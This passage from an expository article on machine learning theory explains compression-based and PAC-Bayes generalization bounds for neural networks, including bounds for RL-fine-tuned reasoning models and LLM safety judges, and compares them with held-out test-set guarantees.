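The number of bits per parameter also falls as models grow. In one set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained character-level models on web text. Uniform guessing over the 96-character vocabulary has a loss of 4.6 nats. With 20 training characters per parameter, the allowed gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. When every model trained on the same 2 billion characters, the bound on the total loss fell from 1.51 nats at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 at 247 million. If the number of bits per parameter keeps falling as a power of model size, the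 allowed gap will approach zero, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

Memorisation also increases the code length. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code-length penalty rose faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

Nobody produces these files for large models, because the sender's search time grows exponentially with the divergence at each step. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length by training the student directly on samples from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. A bound requires only that a code of that length exists. The exact length depends on the random choices, but they estimate that for a model with 100 million parameters it varies by less than 1% with 99% probability.

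### Bounds for fine-tuned models

The code can be much shorter when an existing model needs only a small adjustment. The prior can include that model, so the code has to describe only the change and not its billions of original parameters.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) applies this to a common way of improving reasoning, in which a language model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. The guarantee is a lower limit on the model's accuracy, or how often it answers correctly.

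They first train a teacher in the ordinary way, starting from a model with 4 billion parameters. A student then learns from the teacher while adjusting only a very small set of numbers, and they round each to one of five values. On average, this makes the student's adjustment 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, an adjustment of 5,000 bits would lower the accuracy that the bound guarantees by about 7 percentage points.

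Generated answers are random, so the usual proof does not apply to them directly. Zhu and colleagues solve this by drawing all the random numbers for an answer in advance, independently of the model. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, so the proof applies.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. It was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so the guarantee shows that training improved performance on new problems.

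*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) gives similar bounds for models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. It bounds both the error rate and the Brier loss, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Its smallest adjustment to an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits (2 for each of 32 layers and 16 for a shared scale). With 10,000 labelled responses, even the simple Occam bound would limit the gap to about 6 percentage points.

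Such bounds require the original model to be independent of the examples used for the guarantee, an assumption Lamb and colleagues state. If its earlier training included those examples, the prior would depend on the sample and the proof would fail. The new problems or responses must also come from the same distribution as the examples.

### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Wilson argues that these bounds reflect the reason large networks work. The VC dimension leads people to prevent overfitting by excluding complicated functions from the class. He recommends keeping the class as flexible as possible and adding a preference for simple functions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. He compared ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a degree-15 polynomial that had the same kind of penalty as his degree-150 one. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two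 on all three patterns, at every sample size tested between 10 and 100.

The argument fits the experiment with random labels. A short code may describe a network that has learned a pattern, but not one that has memorised random labels, because the code would have to contain those labels. Wilson cites results by Dziugaite and Roy in which the bound was non-vacuous for real MNIST labels and vacuous for random ones.

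He also gives a reason why training would find compressible functions. Weights take fewer bits to describe if they can change considerably without reducing the network's accuracy. Regions of such weights fill far more of the parameter space than weights that fit the training data but predict badly, and he argues that their share grows with the size of the network. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks predicted new data about as well as networks trained by SGD. On this view, the bias of SGD toward certain solutions may help but isn't necessary.

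This account is plausible, but the bound proves only part of it. The Occam bound applies to a trained network with a given code length, however the network was found. It doesn't prove that training will find a network with a short code. Wilson describes larger models' stronger preference for compressible functions as an open question, and Finzi and colleagues say their analysis doesn't explain why the complexity is low.

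Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how much prior probability falls on classifiers with each level of training error. A good guarantee is therefore possible only if the prior already gave enough probability to classifiers with low training error.

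For 50,000 images with two labels, limiting the gap to 0.1 requires the classifiers in Q to have a total prior probability of at least about 10^(−428). If the prior decided each image's label by a coin flip, classifiers with at most 10% training error would have a total probability of only about 10^(−8000). The prior must therefore favour the right kind of pattern far more than chance does. A short code can provide this, but why real images suit short codes is an empirical question that the bound doesn't settle.

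### Certificates for a stand-in

Many of these guarantees don't cover the model people would actually use. Finzi and colleagues certify a rounded model whose predictions are mixed with about 10% uniform guessing. The requential coding guarantee covers the student, not the teacher that learned from the real data. In the reasoning experiments, the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so the guarantee covers a somewhat weaker model.

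Wilson replies that compressed models often perform almost as well as the originals, and that the fact that they can be compressed is itself informative. Qiu and colleagues point out that ordinary rounding also replaces a model with an approximation. The guarantee applies in full to the compressed model. A similar conclusion about the original requires separate evidence that the two models behave alike on new data.

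### Comparison with a held-out test set

A test set gives a much simpler guarantee. Suppose we keep 10,000 examples out of training, so that the classifier is fixed before we test it on them. Hoeffding's inequality then implies, with 95% confidence, that its risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error, however many parameters it has. In the experiments on reasoning, 4096 held-out problems would have given a margin of about 2 points, compared with 6 to 11 points for the compression bounds, and the mathematics set alone had more than 450,000 problems to draw them from.

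Some of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for networks already work much like this. They use part of the data to train a network that becomes the centre of the prior, and calculate the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that the results usually match what we would get by using the rest as a test set for that first network. The final network often hardly differs from the prior, so almost all the learning happened before the PAC-Bayes bound applied.

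Unlike a test-set bound, a compression bound can use every example for training. Typical splits reserve 10% to 35% of the data for testing, which is expensive when experts have to label each example. Lamb and colleagues add that a test-set bound depends only on the test error and the number of test examples, so it can't be used to tell which kinds of model generalise. Across the five safety judges they adapted, the tightness of the guarantee depended more on the complexity of the adjustment than on the size of the original model.
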